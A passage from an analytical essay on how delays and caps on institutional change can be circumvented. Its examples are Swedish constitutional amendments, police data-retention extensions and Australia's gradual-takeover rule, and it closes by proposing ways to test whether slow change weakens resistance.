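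Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, instead used national scores for cultural traits, with data on up to 128 periods of constitutional history in 54 countries. More individualistic societies amended their constitutions more often, and societies that dislike uncertainty less often. Tarabar and Young also note that measures of how hard a constitution is to amend often don't correlate significantly with amendment rates. The older view still appears in the book chapter *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, which contrasts Ginsburg and Melton's doubts with the political scientist John Burgess's claim that the amending clause is the most important part of a constitution.

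These studies give only limited guidance on drift, because an amendment rate doesn't measure how far each amendment moves the constitution, and a general score for amendment difficulty doesn't isolate the effect of a delay. Requiring a vote in two parliaments may not greatly reduce the number of changes, though it may still give people a chance to stop a particularly bad one.

### Ways around a wait

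A delay is less useful when many proposals wait at once. When Swedes voted in 2026, seven packages of amendments were waiting, and each voter had one parliamentary vote to judge all seven along with everything else the parties had done. The new parliament then approved three packages in one day. A week later it voted on several more and passed them all (Johansson 2026, *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*).

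Several changes waiting at the same time can also get around a per-change cap. Suppose each extension of a retention period is capped at 10 percent of the period in force and takes effect a year after approval. While the period is 30 days, four sponsors can each win approval for three more days. If all four extensions take effect together, the period jumps to 42 days, an increase of 40 percent. To prevent this, the institution can count waiting extensions as if they were already in force.

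The institution could also allow only one proposal on a subject at a time, but then someone could block the subject by proposing a trivial change. A privacy group might every year propose a one-hour extension just to keep out longer ones. The institution can avoid this by collecting all proposals submitted by a certain date and considering the one with the largest predicted gain.

Sponsors may respond to a long wait by putting more into each proposal. The Swedish package of May 2026 made abortion a constitutional right and allowed laws that revoke some dual nationals' citizenship and restrict criminal associations. Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution* reports that members could not vote on the parts separately. The Left Party and the Greens supported the right to abortion but voted against the package because of the other two parts, and the package passed by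 292 votes to 51.

An emergency exemption is another way around a wait. *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the main part of Sweden's constitution, normally requires an amendment to come before parliament at least nine months before the election. Parliament's constitutional committee can waive this rule if five sixths of its members agree. A governing majority usually needs opposition votes to reach that threshold, which makes the exemption hard to abuse.

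A separate Swedish amendment, approved in November 2026, covers how ordinary rules are made in a serious peacetime crisis. According to the Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness (KU8)*, a qualified majority of members can give the government special powers to issue regulations, and parliament can revoke those powers at any time. Johansson reports criticism that this could enable future abuse.

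An expiry date takes effect without a vote, unlike a power to revoke, which helps only if enough members vote to use it. If police want an immediate extension of data retention after an attack, legislators could approve it for six months and require the normal procedure for anything permanent. The baseline should stay at the earlier length, or the emergency will raise the starting point for the next extension.

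Sponsors can also relabel a change to make it seem to concern a different subject. A ministry that must wait to extend the retention period might instead reclassify parking-camera records as "traffic data", which police may keep for longer. Courts can catch some of this with the tests for related proposals that they use against deliberate splitting, but what counts as the same subject is still open to argument.

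The Australian takeover rule avoids most of that argument because it measures an outcome. If an investor gains two points by buying newly issued shares under a different exception, those two points count towards the three, and ASIC refuses to let investors exclude them. Investors' voting power also includes their associates' votes, so investors who act together cannot each claim a separate allowance. A similar rule for police could measure how many days of a typical person's movements they can search, whatever the records are called and whichever agency holds them.

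### Whether slower change weakens resistance

Slow change gives opponents more time to organise, but they may also see less reason to. If people judge what is normal by the last few years, as the evidence on weather suggests, a faster series of changes is much more likely to alarm them. After five years, one extension a year makes the retention period 61 percent longer, while four a year make it almost seven times as long.

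A long gap between extensions can also mean that decision-market prices reflect fewer future extensions. A welfare measure that covers the next five years includes the effects of up to 20 extensions if four are allowed each year, but only five if one is allowed.

The Australian evidence is mixed on whether slow buying goes unnoticed. Da Silva Rosa and colleagues think many investors probably bought slowly to avoid alerting others, who might have driven up the price. But they also observe that calls to abolish the rule tend to follow cases in which a prominent investor moves towards control gradually and openly, as Packer did. Slow buying is easier to notice in Australia than in many other settings because an investor with at least 5 percent of the votes must announce any change of one percentage point or more within two business days.

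A good test would compare fast and slow series of changes that end in the same policy. Suppose some districts, chosen at random, extend retention from 30 to 58 days in seven quarterly steps, while others take seven yearly steps. Researchers would count the objections during each series and ask residents at the end whether they would have accepted the whole increase at once. If people in the slower districts objected less but were just as likely to reject the whole increase, the slower pace probably weakened their resistance. If they were also less likely to reject it, they might have got used to longer retention or seen that it worked well. Researchers would need evidence about its effects to tell which.

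Such an experiment would take about seven years, and many residents would move in the meantime. Takeover records could provide an answer sooner. Researchers could compare fast and slow purchases that added the same number of points in companies of similar size. If slow buying weakens resistance, slow buyers should face fewer rival bids and smaller price rises.
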